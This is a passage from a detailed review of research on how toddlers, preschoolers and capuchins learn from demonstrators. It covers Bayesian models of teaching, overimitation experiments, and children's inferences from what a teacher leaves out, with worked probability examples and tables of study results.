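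The evidence is provisional. The study was under review in 2020, but the preprint did not appear until August 2025, and the laboratory's list of papers on Brown University's website still marks it as a preprint. The 2020 figures may therefore differ from the final ones. The sample is also small. If each child saw only one kind of demonstrator, as the toddlers did, about thirteen children saw each kind.

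The capuchins also learned from the demonstrations, and their copying varied with both the plausibility of A and the demonstrator's communicative cues. The contrast in the title comes from a comparison of Bayesian models, from which Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that children "may be unique" in interpreting the cues as a sign of teaching. Eye contact or a tap on the box could change a monkey's behavior just by directing its attention.

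Other work also suggests that capuchins care about physical plausibility. In *What happened?*, capuchins learned to find a reward from the physical traces it had left, but performed at chance when the cue's link to the reward was arbitrary. Their response to a human teacher is harder to interpret, because animals may learn less from people than from their own kind. Pretot (2018) cites experiments in which cockatoos and chimpanzees learned to use a tool only from a live member of their own species. A monkey that misses a person's intention to teach might still recognise something similar in another monkey.

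### Toddlers mostly skipped the first action

The toddlers began with a baseline session, in which the demonstrator performed one action and a sticker came out. On their first attempt, 37 of the 42 copied that action and not the other one on the box, which shows that they could learn by watching. They then had two sessions, at least a week apart, with the sequence of A and B. A was on the same box as B in one session and on the separate box in the other, and the order varied between children.

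Toddlers touched A before B on only 12 per cent of their activations. They did so more often when A was on the same box as B, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The demonstrator had no reliable effect. Differences at least as large as those between the three groups would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The demonstrator also did not reliably change the effect of the connection. Tecwyn and colleagues expected such a change from a learner who recognises teaching.

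The toddlers might have skipped A because the separate box was further away, or because B was the last thing they had seen the adult do. Tecwyn and colleagues reject both explanations based on a related experiment, described more fully in *One- and two-year-olds grasp that causes must precede their effects* (Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum, 2021). In that experiment, the adult did A, the sticker came out, and then the adult did B. One- and two-year-olds mostly went for A, even when it was on the separate box, so they could evidently reach it and remember it. But they only had to do one action, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they find it hard to do two in a row.

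The procedure may also have discouraged two-step copying. In the baseline session, every toddler got five stickers from a single action, which is good evidence that such boxes need only one. Toddlers also learned from their own turns in the main sessions. The odds of touching A fell by about 30 per cent with each activation, or by roughly three quarters from the first to the fifth. The 12 per cent average therefore partly reflects what they had found out for themselves.

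Under this scoring, a toddler who believed that A alone would work, tried it, got nothing and then tried B would count as having included A. That belief is more natural when A is on the same box, so the effect of the connection may partly reflect attempts to use A by itself.

### Comparing three kinds of learner

To find out which assumptions best explained the toddlers' behaviour, Tecwyn and colleagues fitted models of three learners. The first ignores intention and treats every demonstrator as unknowing. The second is sensitive to intention but treats the teacher as acting intentionally without teaching. The third is sensitive to teaching and applies the appropriate demonstrator model to each adult.

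The models also include two priors. The connection prior, λ, is the probability that the true cause includes an action on the separate box. The length prior, δ, is the probability that the cause is a single action. A value of 0.5 for either prior means no preference. A low λ makes the learner sceptical that the separate box matters, and a high δ makes the learner sceptical that the cause takes two actions.

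The researchers compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of values the researchers adjusted to fit the data, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. The 2k term penalizes models with more adjustable values, since these can fit the data better for that reason alone. If two models' scores differ by Δ, the lower-scoring model has exp(Δ/2) times as much support as the other.

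The learner sensitive to intention had the lowest AIC, with λ = 0.20 and δ = 0.93. Its AIC was 6.29 lower than that of the learner blind to intention, an evidence ratio of about 23 to 1, but only 0.92 lower than that of the learner sensitive to teaching, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Assuming a sensitivity to teaching did not improve the fit. But a ratio of 1.6 to 1 barely separates the two models, so it is weak evidence for the "absence of pedagogical reasoning" that Tecwyn and colleagues say their modelling supported.

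Even the figure of 23 to 1 calls for caution, because the ordinary statistical test found no reliable effect of the demonstrator. The test looks for any difference among the groups, while the model predicts a particular pattern. The two analyses may also handle repeated turns differently. The 42 toddlers could produce up to 420 activations in total, but five turns by one child are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the model treats them as independent, it exaggerates the difference in support.

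The priors affected the fit far more than the choice of learner did. Removing the length prior from the best model worsened its AIC by about 260, and removing both priors worsened it by about 688. The toddlers' λ was close to the preschoolers' 0.23, so the two age groups seem to have been about equally doubtful of the separate box. But adding the length prior did not improve the fit for preschoolers, who apparently found one-step and two-step causes equally plausible.

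However, a δ of 0.93 does not necessarily represent a belief. The model has no term for forgetting a step or for reaching straight for the part that releases the sticker, so anything that made toddlers omit A would raise δ. Tecwyn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which infants struggled with pairs of actions. In one, 29 per cent of 15-month-olds reproduced a two-action sequence in which both actions were necessary, while 39 per cent did only one of the actions. In the other, six of twenty infants aged 14 or 18 months reproduced two actions in the right order. The infants may have thought two-step causes unlikely, or they may just have found two steps difficult to carry out.

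The results of Speidel (2021) fit the second explanation. Children aged two and a half to five watched videos of a puzzle box in which either all four demonstrated steps were useful or unnecessary steps were included. Older preschoolers copied more than younger ones in both cases. If copying improves with age even when every step is useful, the gap between toddlers and preschoolers on the two-action box could come partly from a growing ability to carry out sequences rather than from a new understanding of teaching.

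### How a strong prior hides the demonstrator

If toddlers do expect a single cause, they might behave much the same whether or not they recognised a teacher. We can use the example of the tap and the dial to calculate how much difference to expect. Suppose the tap, A, is on a separate box and the learner begins with a probability of 1/8 for "A", 3/4 for "B" and 1/8 for "A then B". The probabilities of the hypotheses involving the separate box add up to 1/4, the λ that Tecwyn and colleagues used for their predictions before fitting any data. The learner then sees AB followed by a sweet.

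If the demonstrator is unknowing, the posterior for "A then B" equals the prior, 1/8. For an intentional demonstrator, p(AB|h) is 1/2, 1/2 and 1, as before, so the posterior is

(1/8) ÷ (1/16 + 3/8 + 1/8) = 2/9

For the teacher, take the version that shows only successes and expects a learner who assumes random choice. If B alone works, showing B would give that learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and showing AB would leave the belief at 3/4. The teacher shows AB with probability (3/4) ÷ (1 + 3/4) = 3/7. If A alone works, the same calculation gives 1/9. A learner who allows for all this arrives at

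(1/8) ÷ (1/72 + 9/28 + 1/8) = 63/232

or about 0.27. The table compares these results with the original equal priors and with a learner who has the toddlers' δ of 0.93, dividing that probability evenly between "A" and "B" and leaving 0.07 for "A then B".

| Assumed demonstrator | Equal priors | Doubts about the separate box | Doubts about two-step causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
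| Intentional | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Pedagogical, one round | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The demonstrators rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller. Teaching has less effect because the teacher takes the learner's prior into account. A learner who already suspects that B is enough will still suspect it after seeing AB, so a teacher who knows that B is enough has little reason to leave A out. Further rounds of reasoning brought the learner close to certainty that both actions mattered when the priors were equal, but they hardly help when the learner has doubts about the separate box, and the belief levels off at 2/7 (about 0.29).

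With the toddlers' length prior, the belief is only six percentage points higher after teaching than after an intentional demonstration. If toddlers acted in proportion to their beliefs and each gave one response, an experiment would need more than 500 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Tecwyn and colleagues had about fourteen per group if the groups were equal, although each child had several turns. They found no reliable effect, which is what one would expect whether toddlers ignored teaching or understood it but strongly expected a single cause.

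In the table, the gap between the first two columns grows from 0.21 to 0.28 to 0.40 as the cues to intention become clearer, whereas Tecwyn and colleagues predicted that a learner who is sensitive to teaching would distinguish less between the same box and the separate box. The gap would shrink if the learner expected a more selective teacher. A teacher who always showed the best demonstration would never add A if B were enough, so a learner who saw AB would be certain that both actions mattered, whichever box A was on. The predicted pattern, which is missing from the toddlers' data, therefore depends on how selective they expect a teacher to be.

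### Do infants recognise teaching?

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have argued that humans are born prepared to learn from teaching, a theory they call natural pedagogy. On this view, when an adult makes eye contact with infants, speaks to them or looks back and forth between them and an object, the infants pay special attention to what the adult does next and interpret it differently. This would let them learn actions even when they cannot see how those actions work, long before they could explain what a teacher is.

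Another possibility is that a child must first be able to think about what someone else knows and intends. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and it becomes robust at around four. If eye contact and hearing their name are enough, toddlers should respond to the teacher in the puzzle box task much as preschoolers do. If children must also recognise that the teacher intends to help them learn, toddlers might notice the signals without drawing the same conclusion as preschoolers.

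Tecwyn and colleagues favour the second account, and claim in their title that sensitivity to ostension is not sufficient. But their experiment did not measure that sensitivity separately. The toddlers behaved no differently with the teacher than with the intentional demonstrator, so the claim that they noticed the teacher's signals but failed to draw the inference depends on other research.

That research is mixed. Tecwyn and colleagues cite two studies in which toddlers of 18 or 24 months were more likely to copy an adult's method when the adult communicated with them. In another, two-year-olds explored a toy less after someone had taught them one of its functions. But a later study did not replicate a finding that two-year-olds prefer to pass on actions that an adult has taught them. In a further experiment, three-year-olds generalised a new property of an object, such as being magnetic,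 just as much after an intentional demonstration as after a pedagogical one. Even the claim that infants follow an adult's gaze only after communicative signals has been disputed since a critical test in 2018.

All the studies in which communication did affect toddlers involved a single action. Toddlers may therefore recognise teaching and use it when a task has one step, but give more weight to their doubts about two-step causes on the puzzle box. That would contradict a strong form of natural pedagogy, in which a teacher's signals override other information, but not a weaker form in which they are one source of evidence among several. In *Children as cultural explorers*, Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022) cautiously write that the inferences children draw from teaching "may not emerge until later in childhood".

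A better test would compare the two age groups directly, rather than set a positive result from one study beside a null result from another. It would also first show toddlers that an effect can require two actions, as Tecwyn, Mahbub and colleagues did in *Can 1- and 2-year-old toddlers learn causal action sequences?* by showing that B alone did not release a sticker. Toddlers who had learned this on one box could then watch an intentional or a pedagogical demonstrator do A and B on another. If the type of demonstrator still made no difference, a strong expectation of single causes would be a much less convincing explanation.

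## Why children copy steps that are visibly useless

In the experiments with the toy and the puzzle box, children had some reason to suspect that an extra step mattered. But children also copy steps when they know an easier way to get the same result, and even when they can see that a step does nothing. They may be making a sensible guess about causes, misunderstanding them, or responding more to the person than to the object.

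### Infants who switch on a lamp with their heads

In a 1988 study by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. None of the infants in a control group pressed the lamp with their foreheads.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király proposed in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2002) that infants copy an odd action only if it looks like the best one available. In their experiment, 13 infants saw an adult touch a lamp with her head while her hands were free. Another 14 saw her do the same while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69 per cent of the first group touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21 per cent of the second. A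 difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. All the infants also used their hands at some point.

A learner who asks what else the demonstrator could have done would behave this way. Suppose an infant starts with a probability of 1/5 that the head works better than a hand. If it does, the adult will certainly use her head. If a hand works just as well, an adult with free hands will use her head one time in ten. Seeing the head touch then raises the infant's belief to

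(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/10) = 5/7

or about 0.71. An adult whose hands are holding a blanket has to use her head under either hypothesis, so the belief stays at 0.20. Infants who copied in proportion to these beliefs would do so 71 and 20 per cent of the time, very close to the real figures. The match is no evidence for the model, though, because anyone can find two starting numbers that reproduce two results. A more useful prediction concerns direction: if infants understand better why the adult cannot use her hands, they should still rarely copy her.

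In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) repeated the original comparison and got much the same result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. For another group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet. These infants had plenty of time to learn that she was not using her hands, yet 11 of 15 copied the head touch. Beisert and colleagues conclude that the blanket distracted infants in the original experiment, and stopped distracting them once they were used to it.

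Their other test of this idea, which used red smiley faces on the table to distract infants from an adult with free hands, was less successful. Of the 15 infants, 8 still copied her, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of either original group. A defender of the rational account could also say that, after five minutes of play without hands, infants took the head touch for another move in the same game, though it is hard to imagine anyone predicting that in advance.

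A third explanation is that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches their own. In 2011 Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (who had worked on the original study) pointed out that infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean towards the lamp. The adult had done so only when her hands were free, so only then did her posture match theirs. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus and colleagues tested this. Infants often copied an adult who rested each hand on a ball on the table, but less often copied one who held her hands in the air, even though they were free. Beisert and colleagues reply that raised hands are distracting, and that the infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose posture did not match theirs. Buttelmann and Zmyj also argue in *Evaluating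 the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that the posture results have other explanations.

Heimann and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 63 infants in all. Half of the infants in the laboratory and 42 per cent of those at home or in day care copied the head touch, compared with 5 per cent in the baseline sessions. Covering the adult's hands made no reliable difference in either setting. But the laboratory experiment had only ten infants in one group and twenty in the other. If the true effect were as large as the original one, an experiment of that size would miss it about a third of the time. The adult also gave no sign of being cold, so infants may not have realised that the blanket kept her from using her hands. Infants do copy the head touch, but researchers still dispute whether they do so by reasoning about the adult's options.

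### Boxes that children can see into

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment with a puzzle box that had two holes. The demonstrator pushed or dragged a bolt off the top, poked a stick into the hole beneath, then opened a door at the front and pulled out a reward with the stick. The top hole led only to a barrier. Each learner tried both an opaque box and a clear one, in which they could see the stick hit the barrier. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, so practice could not explain a difference in how they treated the two boxes.

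The twelve chimpanzees copied the useless steps on the opaque box but mostly skipped them on the clear one, while children aged three and four copied them on both. Like the chimpanzees, the capuchins in the later puzzle-box study were sensitive to whether a step looked plausible.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this behaviour overimitation and found that it was hard to prevent. Children kept copying when they were in a hurry, when they thought the session was over and they were alone, and even after being warned against unnecessary steps. Lyons and colleagues concluded that watching an adult act deliberately on an object changes what children believe about how the object works.

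A child can see inside a box without understanding how it works. In Horner and Whiten's clear box, the tube holding the reward was still opaque, and a three-year-old might not work out that hitting a barrier with a stick achieves nothing. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, mention evidence that children misjudge which actions matter even on very simple objects. So some of what researchers count as overimitation may be ordinary uncertainty about which actions are necessary.

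### Five explanations and what they predict

Children might infer that a step is probably needed, even if they can't see why. Copying can make sense even if they are not very confident of this. If a sticker is worth fifty times the effort of a tap, tapping is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is needed to get the sticker is above 2 per cent. Children can drop the step after some practice with the object.

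In Lyons and colleagues' account, children do less weighing up and automatically treat deliberate steps as causes, so they can keep believing that a useless step matters despite good evidence that it doesn't.

Two social explanations allow that children may know the step is useless. Children might copy it because they like the demonstrator or want the demonstrator to like them. Or they might see the step as a norm, part of the proper way to do the task, like clinking glasses before drinking.

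Mixed accounts combine these motives. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) proposes that children quickly copy steps that resemble useful actions, such as pressing a button, without asking what the steps are for, but deliberate when a step is plainly unconnected to the result or when they discover a shorter way. Social motives then influence whether they keep the step. The table gives each account's most natural predictions, although its supporters might dispute some of them.

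| Why the child copies | The demonstrator leaves | The demonstrator makes eye contact | Several demonstrators disagree | The child knows a shorter way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step is probably needed | No change | More copying, if it suggests teaching | Little copying once someone succeeds without the step | Less copying |
| Deliberate steps automatically seem causal | No change | Little change | The number of people doing the step should not matter once someone omits it | Copying persists |
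| The child wants to affiliate | Less copying | More copying | The child copies whoever matters most to them | Copying persists if the demonstrator is present |
| The step is a norm | Little change | More copying, if it suggests a lesson | More copying when more people do the step | Copying persists |
| Quick copying, then deliberation | No change at first | Depends on the child's goal | Social motives decide | Less copying, especially if the demonstrator is disliked |

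### When the demonstrator leaves

Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, describe an experiment that favours affiliation as the explanation. Four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. They were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when alone.

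However, a wish to please someone present cannot explain all copying. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact socially with the demonstrator. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults reproduce useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, so copying is not just a childish mistake that people outgrow.

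Schleihauf and Hoehl also left children alone for their turn. The five-year-olds in their study first watched one adult tear up another's picture while a third adult comforted the victim. Either the helper or the wrongdoer then did four useless steps before using a magnetic rod to get a marble out of a clear box. Both adults told the child to get the next marble any way the child liked. The next table combines the two demonstration groups and compares them with children who had seen no demonstration.

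| Useless step | No demonstration (28 children) | After the demonstration (61 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a lever on the box | 50% | 57% |
| Push a button on the box | 11% | 74% |
| Tap the rod into the palm | 0% | 38% |
| Clap | 0% | 16% |

The children did copy, since many of them pressed the button and tapped the rod. Schleihauf and Hoehl emphasise that, as they had predicted, the children copied steps involving the box far more often than the other steps. But half of the children in the baseline group pushed the lever without seeing anyone do it, so part of that gap comes from the appeal of levers and buttons rather than imitation.

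After the children's first turn, the other adult showed that the rod alone was enough. The dual-process account predicts that the demonstrator's character should matter little before this demonstration and more after it. On the first turn, children copied an average of 2.1 useless steps from the helper and 1.6 from the wrongdoer. On the second turn, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0. Contrary to the prediction, the gap shrank, and it was not statistically reliable on either turn.

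Schleihauf and Hoehl support their account by comparing children's copying with the baseline average of 0.6 steps. On the second turn, children who had learned the steps from the helper still performed reliably more of them than the baseline, while those who had learned them from the wrongdoer did not. This does not show that the two groups differed from each other, and the direct test of the predicted pattern found no effect, as they acknowledge. The evidence that children copied less once they knew a shorter way is much stronger.

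### When the demonstrator looks at the child

Marsh and colleagues had 94 children aged five to eight watch an adult do simple things with familiar objects rather than puzzling mechanisms, such as unclipping a box, tapping the lid twice and taking out a toy duck. The experimenter asked the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could, but 62 per cent still copied at least one useless step in five tasks. Those who watched a live demonstrator copied 2.9 useless steps on average, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video.

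The children later rated the useless steps as sillier than the useful ones, so a belief that the steps were needed seems an unlikely reason for most of this copying. In 70 per cent of the live trials, for example, children copied the step of turning a block all the way round before adding it to a tower, though it is hard to see how they could have thought the turn helped. Marsh and colleagues also found that children rated the steps they copied as somewhat sillier than the ones they left out, but this difference only just reached statistical significance.

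Eye contact had a more surprising effect on older children, who copied the useless step less often when the adult paused and looked at them for about a second just before it than when the look came just before a useful step. Younger children copied about equally in both cases. In the musical-toy experiments, by contrast, children shortened the sequence less often after a teacher had shown it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that the look may have prompted older children to think about the step, taken up some of their attention, or made them treat the task as a lesson about the object. They call all three explanations post hoc.

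The finding is fragile because the comparison for older children had a p-value of 0.04 and treated each trial as independent evidence, although every child contributed several. Another laboratory should replicate it before anyone uses it in a theory of imitation.

### When people disagree

In *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly “optimal-” rather than “over-” imitators* (Evans, Laland and colleagues, 2017), children aged four to six watched videos of four women getting a sticker from a clear box. Some or all of the women first slid a door open and shut twice, which had no effect. When all four did this, 86 per cent of the children copied it on their first turn, compared with 41 per cent when three did it and 14 per cent when only one did. Among children who saw no video, 16 per cent did the same.

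Seeing one woman leave out the step is enough to halve the copying. This is a problem for the strongest version of automatic encoding, in which children should keep treating the deliberate step as a cause. A weaker version, in which children correct this belief after seeing someone succeed without the step, can explain the drop in copying but not the gap between 41 and 14 per cent.

That gap is especially informative because children in both groups saw the same evidence about the box, and only the number of people demonstrating each method differed. The lone woman always demonstrated her method three times, while the three who agreed demonstrated theirs once each, so both groups saw three successes with the door step and three without it.

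Evans and colleagues take the result as support for social motives. They suggest that unanimity may create pressure to do things the accepted way, and describe this as a kind of rational imitation of a group, because if everybody does something, there is probably a reason. But the number of demonstrators could also influence a learner who cares only about cause and effect and who considers why demonstrators act as they do. One woman might slide the door three times out of habit, but three women are less likely to share the same pointless habit. The learner might conclude that the step helps, perhaps by making the box more reliable, even though it isn't necessary.

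Children seem to weigh how many people use a method against what they can see for themselves. When the women disagreed only about which of two working methods to use, 76 per cent of the children chose the majority's, but most ignored the majority when the disagreement was about the useless step.

### When the child already knows a way

In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021) gave 131 children aged nine and ten a minute to lift a small bucket out of a bottle using a pipe cleaner or string. The solution was to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook, and 69 per cent got the bucket out. All the children then watched a video of an adult who did something useless before making a hook.

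Children who had failed to solve the problem were more likely to copy the useless step than children who had solved it. The causal explanations predict this, because a child who has solved the problem has less reason to think another step is needed. However, Frick and colleagues did not control which children failed, and those children may have differed in other ways, such as confidence.

Children also copied the useless step more when the adult used the pipe cleaner for both steps than when she used string for the useless one. Frick and colleagues suggest that a tool's usefulness in one step makes the other step look useful too. But the useless step also differed, since the adult made a loop in the pipe cleaner in one case and a circle of string around the bottle in the other. A loop looks somewhat like part of making a hook, and that resemblance could explain the result equally well.

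### Can a model with social goals be wrong?

These results suggest that children have several reasons to copy. A Bayesian model can include them by adding hypotheses about norms to those about causes, and by giving the learner social goals as well as a wish for the reward. In a simple version, the child copies a step when

q × v + n × s + f > c

Here q is the probability that the step is needed, v is the value of the reward, n is the probability that the step is a norm, s is the value of following the norm, f is the value of resembling the demonstrator, and c is the effort of copying.

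This formula easily fits every result above. f falls when the demonstrator leaves, and q and n fall when one person omits the step. When a child finds a shorter way, q falls, so if the child keeps copying, n or f must be high. Eye contact can raise q by suggesting that the demonstrator is teaching, or lower n by making the child think about the object. The formula would also have fit the results if eye contact had increased copying among Marsh and colleagues' older children.

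Rizvanović and colleagues' own experiment illustrates this flexibility. In it, 101 children aged three to six watched one or two adults open a wooden box, with a useless touch of a stick along the way. Rizvanović and colleagues predicted that children would copy the touch more after seeing two adults perform it together, because coordinated action looks like a convention. But 54 per cent copied it after seeing two adults, compared with 64 per cent after seeing one adult do it with one hand, and none of the differences between conditions was reliable. They suggest that the adults interacted too little to seem like partners, or that copying a single adult is already so social that a second adds nothing. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory compatible with this result as well as with the predicted increase.

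Flexibility is not a fatal flaw in rational models, because people probably do copy for more than one reason. Problems arise when researchers infer a child's beliefs and goals from the same copying they want to explain. They could instead measure each quantity separately, estimating q by asking children to predict whether the box will open without the step. Children's protests when a puppet leaves out the step would help estimate n, since children who see a step as a norm sometimes object when others omit it. Researchers could then fix those values and test whether the model predicts how often the same children copy in a new situation.

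One such situation would separate knowledge of machines from knowledge of customs by comparing an engineer who has never met the child's group with a group member who knows how everyone plays the game but not how the box works. On an opaque box, the engineer's extra step should raise q and the group member's should raise n. If the children then see for themselves that the step does nothing, they should drop the engineer's step more readily than the group member's. If they drop both equally, the distinction between causes and norms does not explain their copying as the model claims.

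The model also predicts that copying should fall as the effort a step takes, c, rises. Evans and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues that points this way. The strongest evidence against the model would come from children who correctly predict that the box will open without the step, do not object when others omit it, and have no attachment to the demonstrator. If those children, alone and unobserved, still performed a tiring step much more often than children who had never seen it, neither their beliefs nor their goals would explain why, and a habit of copying deliberate actions would be a better explanation.

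## What children infer from what a teacher does not show

The copying studies looked at how children interpret the steps an adult includes, but a child who takes an adult for a teacher can also learn from what the adult leaves out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) showed preschoolers one function of a new toy that had four, then left them to play with it. Children who had learned that function from a teacher found fewer of the other three than children who had seen it happen by accident.

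### Why an omission can count as evidence

Bonawitz and colleagues begin with an ideal learner and a toy with many parts, an unknown number of which do something. If someone who doesn't know the toy tries a few parts at random, the learner finds out only about those parts. A knowledgeable, helpful teacher would demonstrate every function, because omitting one would leave the learner with more possibilities to consider and so less confidence in the right one. So if the teacher demonstrates one function and stops, the learner can infer that there are no more.

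An example with made-up numbers shows how strong this inference is. Suppose a toy squeaks when someone pulls a tube, and a child thinks there is a 1/2 probability that it also lights up when someone presses a button. An adult then pulls the tube, the toy squeaks, and the adult stops.

An adult who knows nothing about the toy is as likely to handle only the tube whether or not the button works, so the child's belief in the light stays at 1/2. Now suppose the adult is a teacher who shows only things that work. If there is no light, the squeak is all she can show. If there is a light, showing the squeak alone would leave an unassuming learner with a belief of 1/2 in the truth, while showing both functions would raise it to 1. She therefore shows the squeak alone with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the child's belief in the light falls to

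(1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

| Assumed demonstrator | p(squeak only) if there is no light | p(squeak only) if there is a light | Child's belief in the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, tries one part at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Intentional, likes squeaks | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Intentional, picks any function at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Teacher who always starts with the squeak and has to stop there | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
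| Teacher, one round | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Teacher, two rounds | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, write that someone who uses a toy for her own ends provides no information about its other functions. That is true if she only likes squeaks, because she would ignore a light even if the toy had one. But if she might have enjoyed any of the toy's functions, her choosing the squeak is weak evidence that the toy does nothing else.

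The example also assumes that the teacher never demonstrates a part that does nothing. If she could also demonstrate a button that does nothing, she would be equally likely to stop after the squeak whether or not there was a light, and the child's belief would stay at 1/2. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that functions are rare, so that a working part is more worth showing than one that does nothing. Suppose the child starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of a light. A teacher who can show either kind of part stops after the squeak with probability 9/19 if there is no light and 1/11 if there is one, so seeing her stop there lowers the child's estimate to about 2 per cent. The inference therefore depends on what children expect of toys as well as of teachers.

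### Four introductions to a squeaking toy

Bonawitz and colleagues tested only the direction of these predictions, not their size. Children who think a toy does nothing more should explore it less. In the first experiment, 85 four- and five-year-olds played with a toy made of coloured pipes. A yellow tube squeaked when pulled, a hidden button lit up another tube, a pad played notes, and two tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face.

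The teacher said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and pulled a tube twice to make it squeak. The interrupted teacher did the same, but then said that she had forgotten to write something down and had to do it right away. In the accidental version, the adult said that she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by mistake, and repeated the action with surprise. Children in the baseline group only looked at the toy with the adult. In every version, the adult then invited the child to play and "figure out how this toy works".

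| Introduction | Children | Time playing (seconds) | Different actions tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25 | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted teacher | 20 | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 20 | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 206 | 6.2 | n/a | 1.15 |

On each measure, a planned comparison found a difference between the teacher group and the others that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The result for time playing is the least convincing, because children who saw the accident played for about as long as those who had a teacher. Bonawitz and colleagues treat the comparison as if it also showed that the other groups were alike, but it only compares the teacher group's average with the combined average of the rest. Children who saw the accident did more kinds of things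 than those who had a teacher, and the difference in actions remained when the researchers counted only the first minute.

The interrupted-teacher condition was meant to rule out the possibility that children play narrowly whenever a knowledgeable adult looks at them, talks to them and demonstrates something. The interrupted teacher did all three, yet children explored more than with the uninterrupted teacher. On the ideal-learner account, they explored more because she might have been about to show them another function. However, the paper reports no separate test comparing the two teacher groups, and the interrupted group's number of actions in the first minute (3.8) was closer to the teacher group's (3.2) than to the accident group's (4.9). The teacher's sudden memory of an errand might also have distracted children from the lesson.

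### Watching someone else's lesson

If children reason about why a teacher chose a demonstration, it shouldn't matter much whether she is talking to them. A lesson for another child is just as informative if that child knows about as much as the one watching. A lesson for an adult is harder to interpret, because the teacher may have skipped the light on the grounds that the adult already knew about it or wouldn't care.

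The second experiment tested this with 64 children, sixteen in each of four groups. One group had the same direct lesson as in the first experiment. The other three groups watched from about two metres away as the experimenter gave the lesson to another child, gave it to the watching child's parent, or played alone, saying "I like to make my toy squeak".

| What the child saw | Time playing (seconds) | Different actions tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
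|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for the child | 70 | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 105 | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for the parent | 84 | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult playing by herself | 125 | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

This time, the groups did not differ reliably in how long they played, but the other measures separated the first two groups from the last two. The effect therefore did not require direct eye contact or speech. The adult who played by herself was an intentional demonstrator, and her remark gave children a reason for the squeak unrelated to the toy's other functions, as in the second row of the first table.

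Bonawitz and colleagues concede that children may have paid less attention to a lesson for their own parent than to one for an unfamiliar child. They think this is unlikely, since children in both groups were equally likely to learn how to make the toy squeak. They also don't know what difference in knowledge the children had in mind, because a four-year-old might think adults know more about toys, or less.

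### Toddlers, Mayan villages and virtual toys

Preschoolers in American cities have had many lessons from adults, and may have learned from them that lessons tend to be complete. Shneidman and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with 77 two-year-olds in the United States, using a felt toy that beeped. Toddlers spent 66 per cent of their playing time on the beeper after a lesson, compared with 48 per cent after an interrupted lesson and 47 per cent after an accident. Toddlers who had a lesson also tried fewer kinds of action than those in the other groups, including a baseline group that the researchers added later.

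A second experiment compared 30 American children with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where young children learn mostly by watching and adults seldom give them explicit lessons. Each child either had a lesson or watched the experimenter press the beeper while she chatted on the phone. The Mayan children tried an average of 4.2 kinds of action after a lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, and the American children tried 2.9 and 5.5. The size of the effect did not differ reliably between the two cultures, but with fewer than twenty children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Among Mayan children who had a lesson, the older ones spent 85 per cent of their time on the beeper and the younger ones 49 per cent, so experience may still play some part.

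Someone fiddling with a toy during a phone call may not seem to be acting on purpose, so this study comes closer to comparing a teacher with someone acting by accident than with someone demonstrating intentionally. That could be one reason these two-year-olds responded to teaching when the toddlers with the two-action puzzle box did not. Another could be that the felt toy required only one action.

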